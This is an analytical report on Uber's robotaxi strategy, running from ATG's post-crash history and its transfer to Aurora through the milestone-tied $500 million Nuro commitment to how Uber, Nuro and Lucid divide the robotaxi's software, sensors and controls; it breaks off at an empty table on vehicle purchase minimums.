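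At the end of July, less than two years after buying Otto, Uber shut the self-driving truck unit that had grown out of it, saying it wanted to concentrate on cars. By then Uber had also lost the Otto founder it had put in charge and paid to settle a lawsuit about him. Uber Freight, a separate operation that matches shippers with human truckers, continued.

When ATG returned to Pittsburgh's streets in December 2018, it put two employees in the front of each car, as it had done until the autumn before the crash. The cars ran only by day and in dry weather, and a camera system monitored the safety driver for signs of inattention. Together with the changes to the software and brakes, these precautions addressed most of the weaknesses that the NTSB later criticized. The precautions also greatly reduced the number of miles ATG collected per employee.

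Outside investors were still willing to invest in the unit after the crash. In April 2019, 13 months later, Toyota, its parts supplier Denso and the SoftBank Vision Fund, a Japanese-run technology fund, agreed to put $1 billion into ATG, as Uber told shareholders. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). If that valuation included the new money, they bought about 14 percent of the unit.

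The price is weaker evidence of ATG's quality than it looks. SoftBank was already Uber's largest shareholder, and the investment came three weeks before Uber went public. A high valuation for ATG helped support the price of Uber's shares. Toyota and Denso also invested in the hope of building the cars and parts that would carry ATG's system. Still, Toyota is a cautious company and would hardly have invested if it thought the crash had ruined the program.

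Uber received the full $1 billion from investors during 2019, which shifted the cost of ATG to them. ATG and the other technology programs were losing between $72 million and $130 million a quarter after Toyota's payments were subtracted. The investors' money could cover about two to three years of these losses. Uber had warned in its prospectus that ATG would probably need more capital even after this investment.

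### The Aurora deal

Uber received no cash for ATG, although most news reports in December 2020 said that Uber had sold it. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to the US securities regulator, Aurora would acquire ATG through a series of mergers, and Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora when the deal closed. Uber would then own about 26 percent of Aurora. Together with ATG's other investors and the employees who moved, it would own about 40 percent.

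Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving project, had founded the self-driving developer Aurora with two other engineers in 2017. Aurora had 600 employees, and ATG, the unit it was taking over, had 1,200, according to Crowe (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*. Eric Meyhofer, who ran ATG, did not move to Aurora with the unit.

Aurora also received ATG's technology and, it appears, a good deal of cash. At the end of 2020 Uber listed $517 million of ATG's assets as held for sale, and it had moved $349 million in cash into that category. The cash was probably what remained of the outside investors' $1 billion. If it went to Aurora with the unit, Uber's $400 million was just over half of the cash Aurora gained.

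The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, four times its 2019 valuation, so the 40 percent stake that went to Uber and ATG's investors and staff was worth $4 billion. Reuters valued ATG at that amount, 45 percent less than the year before. The fall may have been larger, because Uber's filing gives the 40 percent as the holding after Uber invested $400 million in Aurora, which means that money bought part of the stake. Without the $400 million, ATG was worth about $3.6 billion, half its 2019 valuation.

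Uber's own 26 percent of Aurora was worth $2.6 billion on the same basis, and Uber had just paid $400 million toward it. On paper, it had exchanged ATG for the other $2.2 billion or so in shares, close to what it had spent on the program since 2016. But Aurora was a private company with no product on sale, and nobody could tell what its shares would sell for on the open market.

Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board. Fortune (2020) reported that Uber would name a second director and that the deal guaranteed Aurora's cars would launch on Uber's network. The filing, however, commits the two companies only to "collaborate" on launching self-driving vehicles on Uber's app, and it gives no date, number of cars or penalty for delay.

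### What became of the stake and of Aurora

Uber's stake in Aurora looked like a success for about a year. Uber recorded a $1.6 billion gain on the transfer of ATG in the first quarter of 2021. Without it, Uber would have lost about $1.7 billion that quarter instead of $108 million. It recorded another $471 million gain in the second quarter because its Aurora shares had risen in value, and it reported that the increase for the year had reached $573 million by September.

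Aurora listed on the stock market in November 2021. Its share price fell by about 90 percent during 2022, as investors turned away from technology companies with no revenue, and Uber recorded a loss of about $3 billion on its stake. The shares have since recovered part of that fall. All the gains and losses were changes in the stake's estimated value, so Uber could never count on the $1.6 billion gain, and the figures are little help in judging whether it was right to give up ATG.

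Uber's larger disappointment was that Aurora did not bring it robotaxis. On the day of the deal, Aurora announced that its first product would be a system for heavy trucks, which ATG's engineers would help build, and that work on cars would continue alongside it. In the same announcement, Khosrowshahi said he looked forward to having Aurora's system on the Uber network "in the years ahead".

Trucks made sense for Aurora because highways have no pedestrians and few intersections, freight companies struggle to find long-distance drivers, and a truck can earn money on a single route that the developer has mapped thoroughly. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in the spring of 2025, started driving at night that July, and opened a driverless route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso in October. In January 2026 it completed a link with McLeod Software, whose programs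 many trucking companies use to assign loads, so they can book Aurora's trucks as they would any other.

Uber closed its truck unit in 2018 to concentrate on cars, but then became a large shareholder in Aurora, which put trucks first. With a board seat and 26 percent of the shares, Uber could advise Aurora but not direct it. The $400 million was a single payment that did not depend on Aurora putting a car on Uber's app. Uber's agreement with Nuro ties part of the money to specific steps toward a robotaxi service. The experience with Aurora is a plausible reason for those terms, although neither company has publicly made the connection.

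### Why Uber gave up ATG

Uber's behavior after the crash fits poorly with the most familiar explanation for the program's end, that Herzberg's death made the company lose faith in it. Uber increased its spending on the program in 2018, agreed that August to put the system into Toyota's vehicles, and then sought $1 billion to continue. The crash did slow ATG down, because its cars were off the road for months and returned cautiously.

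That delay mattered because ATG was already behind Waymo. In October 2020, two months before the Aurora deal, Waymo opened a robotaxi service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. ATG had never offered such a ride. Its valuation fell between April 2019 and December 2020, which suggests that investors also thought it was behind, though the pandemic had made them less patient as well.

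The pandemic hit Uber's main business hard. Revenue from rides fell by about two thirds in the second quarter of 2020 compared with a year earlier, according to Uber's figures. Uber had laid off thousands of employees by May and reported a first-quarter loss of $2.95 billion (Abril, 2020, *Uber's food delivery helps cushion the blow of COVID-19 on rides business*).

But Uber had enough money to keep ATG. More than half of that first-quarter loss came from writing down investments, chiefly its stake in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, which used no cash. Food delivery more than doubled over the year, and Uber ended 2020 with $6.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In December, around the time of the Aurora deal, it completed its purchase of the delivery service Postmates, and soon afterward it agreed to pay about $1.1 billion in stock and cash for Drizly, an alcohol delivery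 service. That price was almost four times what ATG and the other technology programs were losing in a year by then.

ATG also had the $349 million in cash. At its late-2020 rate of loss, that would have lasted nearly five quarters, until early 2022. After that, Uber would have had to fund ATG itself or find new investors, probably at a much lower valuation than in 2019. Uber made the Aurora deal while ATG still had something to offer a partner.

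Uber's promise to become profitable explains the timing better than a shortage of cash does. The company had told shareholders it would be profitable in 2021 as measured by adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, taxes, depreciation, stock-based pay and some one-time costs. ATG's losses counted in full on this measure, even when Toyota and SoftBank had supplied the money. ATG and the other technology programs made up 21 percent of Uber's adjusted loss in the last quarter of 2019 and 16 percent a year later.

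In the last quarter of 2021 Uber reported an adjusted profit of $86 million. If ATG and the other programs had still been losing $72 million a quarter, that profit would have fallen to $14 million. If they had been losing $130 million, as they were two years earlier, Uber would have reported an adjusted loss of $44 million and missed its target for the quarter.

Uber's executives described the decision in similar terms. Nelson Chai, the chief financial officer, listed ATG with Jump, the electric-bike business that Uber had also given up in 2020, and said such decisions had made the company "much more focused". Uber got rid of its flying-taxi project in the same month as ATG, and it had already sold its European freight business and its food delivery service in India. Companies usually present a retreat as a gain in focus, so Chai's words are weak evidence of Uber's motive. The other sales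 are better evidence, because those businesses had no connection to the crash.

Pressure for profit was therefore probably the main reason, and the pandemic made it urgent. Slow technical progress made ATG an obvious candidate for sale, since it was years from earning money and would soon need more. The crash, the Waymo lawsuit and the difficulty of the problem all contributed to that slow progress. Uber has not published the analysis behind its decision, so nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered, or whether ATG would have had a product by 2020 without the crash.

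## How the Nuro commitment is structured

When Uber agreed to back Nuro in July 2025, Nuro had spent most of its history on delivery robots but had given up that business. Its founders, Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu, had worked on the Google project that became Waymo, according to OODA Loop. A company that licenses its technology earns little until its customers have cars on the road, so Nuro needed investors to fund several more years of development.

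### From delivery robots to licensed software

Delivery robots looked like an easier start than taxis because they carried no passengers who could get hurt or grow impatient with slow travel. By May 2026 Nuro had held a California driverless testing permit for six years, but until that month it covered only a low-speed delivery vehicle, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. Nuro therefore knew how to run a vehicle without a safety driver, though at lower speeds than a taxi needs.

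The robots were also expensive, because Nuro had to develop a vehicle as well as the software to drive it. Nuro could afford this while investors were generous. In November 2021 it raised $600 million at a valuation of $8.6 billion, its highest so far, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

Uber and Nuro first became partners in September 2022, when they signed a ten-year agreement for Nuro's vehicles to deliver Uber Eats orders, starting in Houston and Mountain View, California. Two months later Nuro laid off about a fifth of its staff. In May 2023 it laid off about 30 percent of the remaining employees and put off building its newest robot in large numbers. In September 2024, two years into the agreement, Nuro scrapped the delivery-vehicle program and announced that it would license its technology for robotaxis and privately owned cars.

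Licensing shifted the cost of vehicles to carmakers and fleet owners, but the funding round that closed in August 2025 valued Nuro at $6 billion, 30 percent below its 2021 peak. It raised $203 million, about a third as much as the 2021 round. Sriram, who covered the round for Reuters, noted that many startups from the 2021 boom were raising money at lower valuations as investors turned toward artificial intelligence. A Nuro spokesperson called the result "a strong outcome for the current market environment." That is fair for a company that had recently changed its product and cut its staff twice, but $203 million would not last a self-driving developer long. ATG and Uber's other technology programs had cost more than that in every year from 2017 to 2019.

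By then Nuro had raised more than $2.3 billion. Uber committed about a fifth of that amount and gained access to technology that other investors had already financed, although some of their money had gone into robots that Nuro no longer makes.

### The three parts of the $500 million

The first part of Uber's commitment is its share of Nuro's $203 million round, which investors call the Series E. Nuro raised the money in two steps. It announced $106 million in April 2025, from investors that included Fidelity, Tiger Global and clients of T. Rowe Price. It announced the other $97 million and the close of the round on August 21, five weeks after announcing its partnership with Uber and Lucid.

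Uber appears only among the August investors, and Sriram described it as new to the company. Its contribution must therefore have been less than $97 million. It was probably much less, because five other investors shared that sum: Nvidia, Baillie Gifford, Icehouse Ventures, Kindred Ventures and Pledge Ventures. Even if Uber had supplied all $97 million, the rest of its commitment would be:

$500 million − $97 million = $403 million

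More than $400 million is therefore in the other two parts, the later investment that neither company announced and the payments tied to milestones. Reuters' sources said the later investment was significantly larger than the first but gave no amount, so the possible splits vary widely. If Uber invested $40 million in the round and $100 million later, $360 million would depend on milestones. If it invested $90 million and then $250 million, only $160 million would. The split matters because Uber can still withhold only the milestone payments.

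The three parts may also overlap. In its August 2025 announcement, Nuro said Uber's investment depended on "a schedule of development and commercial milestones" and that the round included part of that investment. Uber may have made its first payment because Nuro had already met a target, or it may have paid that portion in advance and attached conditions to the rest. The later investment may have had conditions too. Reuters' three-part breakdown is a good guide to how the total grew, but the contract may divide the money differently.

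### Uber's accounts do not mention Nuro

Uber's quarterly filings to US regulators do not show how large the Nuro commitment is. The accounts and notes in Uber's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, name its stakes in Aurora, Didi and the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, but group most of its other stakes in private companies on a single line. The total on that line rose from $1,455 million to $1,800 million during the quarter. Uber spent $332 million on shares in private companies in that period, up from $179 million in the same quarter a year earlier.

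Uber's unannounced second investment in Nuro could be part of that $332 million. If Uber made it in that quarter by buying shares, it was at most $332 million. But Reuters did not report its date, and Uber was also investing in other self-driving developers and in companies that own fleets of vehicles, so the increase is not evidence of a large payment to Nuro.

The commitments section of Uber's 2025 annual report, *Note 14*, covers lawsuits, tax disputes and promises to compensate business partners for losses. It does not mention money promised to Nuro, although Uber had made the promise seven months before it filed the report. The most likely reason is that the amount is small for Uber. The $500 million is less than 1 percent of Uber's assets, and the company spent six times as much buying back its own shares in the first quarter of 2026. A promise that depends on another company's progress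 is also not yet a debt. These filings therefore neither confirm nor contradict Reuters' total.

### How much of Nuro Uber might own

The American Bazaar reported that the $6 billion figure is a post-money valuation, so it includes the $203 million investors had just put in. At that valuation, a $500 million stake would equal 8.3 percent of Nuro.

Uber did not invest it all in that round, however, and a company that issues new shares makes every existing share a smaller fraction of the whole. Suppose that Uber bought $97 million of shares in the round and another $403 million later at the same price, and that nobody else invested. Its stake would then be:

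$500 million ÷ ($6,000 million + $403 million) = 7.8 percent

The price of the later shares may well have been different. If investors had valued Nuro at only $4 billion by then, Uber would own about 10.6 percent in total for the same money. If Nuro had returned to its 2021 valuation of $8.6 billion, Uber would own about 6 percent. These stakes would all be far smaller than the 26 percent of Aurora that Uber received for ATG and $400 million, and none would give Uber control of Nuro.

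Uber's stake is unknown for reasons beyond the price. Other investors may have bought shares since August 2025, which would reduce Uber's percentage. Some of Uber's investment may also be in convertible notes, which are loans that Uber can exchange for a company's shares after certain events. Its first-quarter filing describes such notes but does not name the borrowers. Some of the milestone money could also be payment for engineering work rather than shares, like the money Toyota once paid ATG.

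If the milestone payments do buy shares, the number Uber gets depends on when the companies set the price. If they fixed it in July 2025, Uber could wait until Nuro had proved that its cars work without a driver and then buy more of the company at the old valuation. Nuro would benefit from its progress if the price were set at each milestone instead, since it would give up fewer shares for the same money. Neither company has disclosed which method they chose.

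### Which targets Nuro has met

The payments Nuro had already earned by June may matter more than the headline sum, as Burnett suggests in a trade publication on self-driving cars. They show that the agreement was working. But nobody has described the first targets, and companies often make early targets easy, so meeting them is limited evidence that Nuro can meet the harder ones.

Reuters did describe the next three. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026:

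| Target | Expected date, as reported in June 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on public roads without a safety driver | Later in 2026 | Met; testing announced on November 24 |
| Carrying passengers in driverless cars | By the end of 2026 | Pending, with less than a month left |
| Expanding the service | 2027 | Pending, not yet due |

Nuro has met the target as Reuters described it, but nobody has reported whether the November test released any money. The contract is private and may require more than a first drive, such as a certain number of cars, miles or weeks without a serious incident.

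Whether Nuro meets the passenger target on time may depend on who counts as a passenger. Uber employees will be the first to ride in the driverless cars, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, reports that those rides will begin "soon". Nuro could still meet the target in December if employees count, but it will miss it if the contract requires members of the public, because the companies have moved the public launch to the first quarter of 2027.

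Nuro may also need further permission from the state. EVMagz reported earlier in 2026 that Nuro's permits let it carry passengers only with a safety driver in the car and barred it from charging fares. Waiting for approval could therefore delay a payment even if the cars were ready.

The launch delay also leaves less time for expansion. In August, on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi still listed the Nuro and Lucid service among the launches due by the end of the year. If it opens in March 2027 instead of December 2026, it will have three fewer months to reach other cities before 2027 ends. Reuters did not report how many cities or cars would count as an expansion, so a modest one might be enough.

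### What Uber says it gets for the money

On the same call, Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that Uber usually buys shares in its self-driving software partners and sets milestones for them. In return, Uber gets what he called "roadmap visibility" and priority when a partner's technology is ready for commercial use. He did not mention Nuro by name, but its agreement closely fits his description.

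"Roadmap visibility" means knowing what a partner plans to build and when it will probably be ready. Uber needs this information because it has to arrange vehicles, depots and permission to operate long before a service opens. To agree on a schedule of milestones, Nuro has to tell Uber what it expects to achieve by each date. As Nuro meets or misses each target, Uber can judge how far to trust the remaining dates.

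Being at the front of the line means getting a developer's technology before its other customers do. At first a developer can support only a few cities and vehicle models, because each one needs its own mapping, testing and engineering staff. A customer that has paid the developer to meet targets in the customer's own program has a strong claim on the engineers' time. Uber had no such claim at Aurora, which put trucks first.

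Priority gives Uber less than exclusivity would. Uber has exclusive rights to rides in the Lucid robotaxi, but Nuro can license the same system to carmakers and, as far as the companies have disclosed, to other ride services. Krishnamurthy was also speaking to shareholders who wanted to know what they would get from about $10 billion of planned spending on self-driving cars, so he had reason to present the benefits favorably.

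### How milestone payments help both companies

The main benefit to Uber of paying in stages is a smaller loss if Nuro fails. Suppose Uber promised $400 million in four equal payments, each tied to a target, and Nuro met the first target but never reached the second. Uber would have paid $100 million and could keep the other $300 million. If it had paid everything at the start, it could recover money only by selling its shares in a company that had just failed. Venture capital investors often pay in stages for the same reason.

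Paying in stages also lets Uber postpone a decision until it knows more. In July 2025 Uber could not tell whether Nuro's system would work in a Lucid Gravity without a safety driver. It pays part of the money only after that test, so it does not have to guess. Uber had no such protection with ATG, whose engineers it paid every month whether or not the cars improved.

Nuro gets less certainty than it would from a single payment, but the total promised is probably larger, because an investor that can stop paying will usually commit more than one that has to pay at once. The commitment can also help Nuro raise money from other investors by showing them that a very large customer wants the product. When Nuro meets a target and Uber pays, those investors also learn that a company with access to Nuro's plans is satisfied with its progress.

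Krishnamurthy said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. If that average held for Nuro, it would raise $1.25 billion from others alongside Uber's $500 million. But the figure combines several partners, and it doesn't measure how much money Uber attracted, because some of those investors would have put in money without Uber. More than half of Nuro's 2025 round, for example, came from investors announced three months before the Uber partnership.

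### When a date matters more than readiness

A target with a deadline rewards a company for meeting it, even if its self-driving car isn't ready. A developer could meet a target for driverless testing by sending one car around an easy route on a quiet morning. If a large payment depended on meeting that target by the end of December, managers would have a reason to accept a doubtful result. In the months before the Tempe crash, ATG's managers urged its drivers to "crush miles" even though no outside payment was at stake.

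The contract may guard against this. Uber could require an independent safety review before it pays, or measure how often remote staff have to help the cars rather than how soon the cars are on the road. Neither company has said whether the agreement contains such terms. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said Uber's most important milestones were launches and the number of cities with a service, first with a human in the car and then without. He also mentioned the quality of the service and the number of trips each vehicle makes, but those come after a launch.

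Nuro's behavior in 2026 is mildly reassuring. In May, California gave it permission to test the Gravity without a safety driver, but Nuro told TechCrunch that it was not ready, and it waited six more months. The companies had also planned to launch to the public by the end of the year, but they delayed the launch. A developer that cared only about the next payment would probably have started testing sooner. But Nuro began driverless testing only five weeks before the end of the year, so the deadline may have influenced its timing.

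### Why Uber might pay even if Nuro misses a target

Milestones protect Uber only if it is willing to withhold the money. Nuro would be hard to replace, because Uber has put $500 million into Lucid and plans to deploy at least 35,000 Lucid vehicles built around Nuro's system. If Nuro ran out of cash just short of a target, Uber would risk losing much more than the payment it had withheld, so it would have good reason to extend the deadline, accept a weaker result or lend Nuro the money.

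Economists call this a soft budget constraint. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to meet the original terms, and each new investment by the rescuer makes another rescue more likely. The delay of the public launch to 2027 could be the first test of whether Uber will hold Nuro to its terms. If the passenger target depended on that launch, Uber has either moved the deadline or prepared to withhold a payment, and neither company has disclosed which.

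Uber also has its own reasons to want targets met on time. Khosrowshahi told shareholders in August that robotaxis would be available through Uber in 15 cities by the end of 2026, up from seven, and named the Nuro launch as one of the upcoming ones. Uber is supposed to judge whether Nuro is ready while under pressure from shareholders to show progress. An outside assessor would be a better judge, but the companies have not announced one.

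Renegotiation can hurt Nuro as well. If Nuro is short of money and slightly late on a milestone, Uber could demand cheaper shares or a lower license fee in return for paying anyway. Nuro would find it hard to refuse, because other investors would probably see the missed milestone as a warning and offer worse terms.

### Nuro's dependence on Uber

How easily Uber could impose such terms depends on where else Nuro can get money. Other investors put between $106 million and $203 million into the 2025 round. Uber's commitment of nearly $500 million is between 71 and 83 percent of the money that investors are known to have given or promised Nuro since 2021. The share would be lower if Nuro has raised money from others that it has not announced.

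Uber is also the customer for Nuro's first robotaxi service, so a dispute could threaten both Nuro's funding from Uber and its revenue. If most of Nuro's income depends on targets in Uber's program, its engineers will tend to focus on those targets, and products for other customers may have to wait. Uber wants that priority, but it would leave Nuro with fewer customers to turn to if the partnership failed.

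Nuro is looking for other customers. In March 2026 it began testing in Tokyo, and Andrew Chapin, its chief operating officer, called Japanese carmakers "very interesting potential customers to us in the future", according to Bloomberg's *US Self-Driving Startup Nuro Begins Testing on Tokyo Streets* (2026). Toyota, which helped fund ATG in 2019, is among Nuro's backers. Nuro has since opened an office near Munich, close to several German carmakers. Its work for Uber may help it attract carmakers, because a car that drives safely around the Bay Area without a human driver is a better advertisement than a test vehicle with a safety driver.

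But carmakers take years to put a new system into production, and Chapin spoke only of potential customers. Until one of them signs a large contract, Nuro has more to lose than Uber if the partnership ends. Uber could turn to several other developers, although it would have to find one whose system could work in its Lucid cars.

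## Who supplies what in the Uber, Nuro and Lucid robotaxi

Passengers in the planned robotaxi will deal only with Uber, which sells the ride and manages the car. Nuro's software drives the car, and Lucid's motors, steering and brakes carry out the software's commands.

### One ride from request to drop-off

The rider enters a destination in Uber's app. Uber sets the fare and decides whether to send a robotaxi or a human driver. It can send a robotaxi only if Nuro's system can handle the whole trip, including the roads, speed limits and weather.

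Nuro's software drives the empty car to the pickup point. When the rider gets in, a screen in the back shows a greeting with their name and a button to start the ride. *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (Chowdhry, 2026) credits Uber with designing this in-car experience.

If someone is in a crosswalk when the car needs to turn right across it, Nuro's software detects the pedestrian, determines that the car should wait and sets a rate of slowing. Lucid's controls work out how to slow the car at that rate. Uber's screen shows the planned turn and that the car is waiting for pedestrians. This is useful because, as GeekRadar points out, a passenger in the back may not be able to see the pedestrian and has no driver to ask.

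The rider can also use the screens to contact support or ask the car to pull over. After the drop-off, Uber collects the fare and sends the car to another rider or to a depot. Uber or a fleet company it appoints will charge, clean and park the cars. Lucid will handle warranty repairs under a separate service agreement.

### How remote assistance works

A driverless car sometimes meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as a construction crew blocking its lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The car slows or stops and sends its camera views to a remote worker, who might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path around the obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against what the car's sensors detect, then drives the car. The remote worker normally does not steer or brake.

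Network delay is the main reason for this arrangement. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 meters a second. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the remote worker and the command takes another quarter to return, the car travels 10 meters before it responds, even if the worker reacts instantly. Remote assistance can get a stopped car moving again, but it cannot prevent a crash that is a second or two away. Without a safety driver, Nuro's software and Lucid's brakes have to handle those emergencies.

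One worker can help many cars as long as requests for help are rare. If each car needed one minute of help every two hours, one worker could in theory cover 120 cars. In practice the number would be much lower, because requests arrive together. For example, a power cut that darkened a district's traffic lights could stop dozens of cars at once.

Uber will probably provide remote assistance for the cars along with its fleet services. It would then have some influence over how the cars behave on the road, although Nuro would still have to decide when the software sends a request for help and which suggestions it accepts. Customer support is a separate job that involves helping riders with problems such as a lost phone or a wrong address.

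### Cameras, lidar and radar

The Nuro Driver uses three main kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses that the others can cover. Nuro's *Autonomous driving for all roads and rides* lists automotive cameras, solid-state lidars and imaging radars:

- Cameras record color and fine detail. Only they can read a traffic light, a sign or a brake light. They are worse at measuring distance, and darkness or low sun can blind them.
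- Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds came from an object 30 meters away. Many such pulses produce a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, by day or night. Heavy rain and fog scatter the light. A solid-state lidar has no large spinning parts, which makes it cheaper and sturdier, but each unit usually covers only part of the view, so a car needs several.
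- Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog much better than light does. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the reflected wave. Ordinary car radar gives a coarse picture. Imaging radar uses more antennas to separate objects that are close together.

Radar measures speed only toward or away from the sensor, so a person walking straight across the road ahead appears to have almost no speed of their own. To predict where that person will be, the software has to compare their position from one moment to the next, which ATG's software failed to do properly in Tempe.

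Nuro arranges its sensors with overlapping views all around the car, so losing one does not leave a blind side, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Nvidia's *Ready to Roll* describes two other parts of the system: microphones to detect sirens and equipment to clean the sensors.

### The computer and the driving model

All this data goes to a computer built around Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, a chip for running large neural networks in cars. Nuro (2024) announced in March of that year that it would use Thor, and EVMagz reports that the Lucid robotaxi runs on it. This single computer processes the sensor data and drives the car, jobs that older designs often spread over several smaller computers.

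Central computing saves wiring and lets the software combine data from all the sensors early, but a single failure could disable the whole system. Nvidia's robotaxi design, outlined in *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, uses two Thor chips so that the car can keep driving if one fails. It has 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. These figures give an idea of the scale of such a system, but Nuro chose its own sensors, and its product page does not list how many sensors or chips it uses.

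This computer runs what Nuro calls an end-to-end AI model. ATG's software handled detection, classification, prediction and planning as separate steps, and engineers had written many of the rules connecting them. An end-to-end model uses examples of driving to learn the whole task of turning sensor data into a planned path. It does not have to classify a person pushing a bicycle before predicting where she will go, so it would avoid the changes in classification that misled ATG's software in Tempe.

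It could make other mistakes that are harder to explain. The NTSB could trace ATG's error almost tenth by tenth of a second because the software logged a classification and a prediction at each step. A neural network's internal calculations have no such labels, so engineers may know that it chose a bad path without knowing why. They also cannot correct it by rewriting one rule, and usually have to retrain it and check that it has not become worse at something else.

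Nuro combines the model with "reliable safeguards" but does not describe them on its page. In a common arrangement, a separate, simpler program checks each path the model proposes. It rejects any path that would hit a detected object, run a red light or require more grip than the tires have, and it can order a controlled stop. These checks are easier to test than the model because engineers write them as explicit rules. But they depend on the same sensors, and the rules can be wrong, like the one-second braking delay that ATG intended as a protection.

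The Nuro Driver also uses maps. Many self-driving systems depend on detailed maps that a company has to survey and keep up to date. Nuro is developing a cheaper method that uses a rough stored map as a first guess and corrects it with live sensor data. The software works out the car's exact position, finds features such as lane lines as it drives, and adjusts when road layouts or traffic controls change. If this works well, Nuro can enter new cities faster, which Uber needs because it wants the service in dozens of markets. Nuro says it is still developing the method, so the first service area may depend on more conventional mapping.

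### How Nuro fits its system to a Lucid

Nuro's earlier driverless vehicles were small and slow, while the Gravity is a large, fast SUV. Software trained to drive one vehicle must be adapted to another with a different width, turning circle, weight and braking response. The sensors also sit in different places, and the software needs precise measurements of their position and direction. A one-degree error in a sensor's direction misplaces an object 50 meters away by almost a meter, enough to make a parked car appear to be partly in the robotaxi's lane. Nuro says its software can recalibrate the sensors while the car is driving.

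Nuro gives Lucid reference specifications for the changes a standard Gravity needs. Most of the visible changes are added sensors. A ring-shaped roof unit, which the companies call a halo, holds cameras, lidar and radar. Lucid's *Compromise Nothing* (2026) explains that the halo bolts to the existing roof-rack mounts, so Lucid did not have to redesign the body. Other sensors fit into the spoiler and fenders. Inside, Lucid fixed the cup-holder trays and armrests in place and simplified the center console so that fewer parts could break.

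The connection between the driving software and the car's controls is less visible but more important. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) uses braking as an example. Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's controls determine how to achieve it. The motors can slow the car and return energy to the battery, while the hydraulic brakes supply the rest of the braking force. The right mix changes from moment to moment, partly because a full battery can absorb little energy.

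A short calculation shows why a requested rate is more useful than a requested braking force. Suppose an SUV weighs 2,700 kilograms and the software wants it to slow at 3 meters per second squared. Force is mass times acceleration:

2,700 × 3 = 8,100 newtons

With 300 kilograms of passengers and luggage added, the same 8,100 newtons would slow the car at only 2.7 meters per second squared, and it would need about 59 meters to stop from 40 mph instead of 53. With Lucid's interface, Nuro's software requests a deceleration of 3 meters per second squared, and Lucid's controls compensate for the weight. Software that commanded force would have to estimate the load on every trip.

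Nuro still has to learn how the Gravity responds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, the car travels 3.6 meters at 40 mph before it begins to slow. The software has to allow for that distance and for the car's maximum braking on a wet road. Lucid's sensors report how much braking force is available, so the software can plan with a current figure.

### Duplicate steering and brakes

When power steering or brake assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can turn the wheel or press the pedal harder. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so it needs a second way to steer and brake, with backup power and communications to run them.

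Lucid uses duplicate sensors to measure steering angle, steering torque, brake pressure and brake position. The brakes are "fail-operational", meaning the car can still stop in a stable way after a component fails. Taoufiq Boussaid, Lucid's chief financial officer, told EVMagz that the Gravity already had the duplicate systems a robotaxi needs and required only minimal changes. Lucid has an interest in saying so, but the existing roof mounts and unchanged frame support his claim, at least for the body.

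Lucid does not mention automatic emergency braking in its description of the controls. Ordinary drivers of its cars rely on this system, but it can conflict with the driving software, as ATG found with its Volvos. Lucid's interface makes such a conflict easier to avoid, since all of Nuro's braking requests pass through Lucid's controls. But the companies would still have to decide which takes priority when Nuro's software commands the car to continue and the car's own safety system commands it to stop.

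Before deployment, Lucid runs hardware-in-the-loop tests of the controls, in which engineers connect the real controllers to a simulated car and can fake a sensor failure without endangering anyone. It also runs tests on closed courses, in extreme temperatures and with the driving software in control.

### From the assembly line to software updates

Lucid plans to install the commercial fleet's sensors and computer during assembly in Arizona, whereas ATG added its equipment to finished Volvos. Factory installation should place each sensor more consistently and take less labor per car, which matters far more for thousands of robotaxis than for a test fleet.

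Nuro's self-driving software will be installed after the cars leave the factory, when Uber commissions them, according to the joint announcement reproduced by O'Melveny (2025), the law firm that advised Lucid. Nuro will later send updates over the air through connections that Lucid provides. Under the July 2025 contract between Uber and Lucid, Lucid will not test, approve or install these updates and is not liable for defects in them.

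This division is clear, but Nuro could change the driving software of the whole fleet overnight without Lucid testing the new version on its car. If the new software braked later, for instance, the car would depend more on how quickly its brakes respond. Nuro would therefore need to repeat at least some of the vehicle tests itself.

Lucid generally needs Uber's written consent to alter the robotaxi, unless the change is required by law, corrects a hazard or performance problem, or does not affect Nuro's specifications. Uber and Lucid each appoint two people to a committee that meets at least monthly. Nuro has no seat on it, but the contract requires Lucid to work with Nuro so that changes do not cause faults.

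The contract also covers faults that occur only when the car and the software work together, which it defines as interoperability issues. For example, Nuro's software might be designed for brakes that respond within 0.2 seconds, when they sometimes take 0.3. The Gravity would pass its tests without the software, and the software might perform perfectly in simulation. The contract provides for an investigation of the cause and divides responsibility for the repair according to each side's share of the fault. ATG's engineers could correct most faults without another company's help because they had fewer boundaries between companies to manage, though they had one with Volvo.

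### The vehicle agreement

Under the first contract, Uber and the fleet operators it chooses agreed to buy at least 20,000 Gravity robotaxis. They had to buy 10,000 during an initial period, whose length the public copy omits, and the rest within six years of the start of production. Uber could replace up to 10,000 of the Gravitys under certain conditions.

On April 14, 2026 Uber signed a second contract, for at least 25,000 robotaxis based on Lucid's planned midsize model. Lucid's summary of the terms that Uber accepted puts the new combined minimum at 35,000, so the replacement clause must have cut the Gravity minimum in half:

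| Date | Minimum Gravitys | Minimum midsize cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
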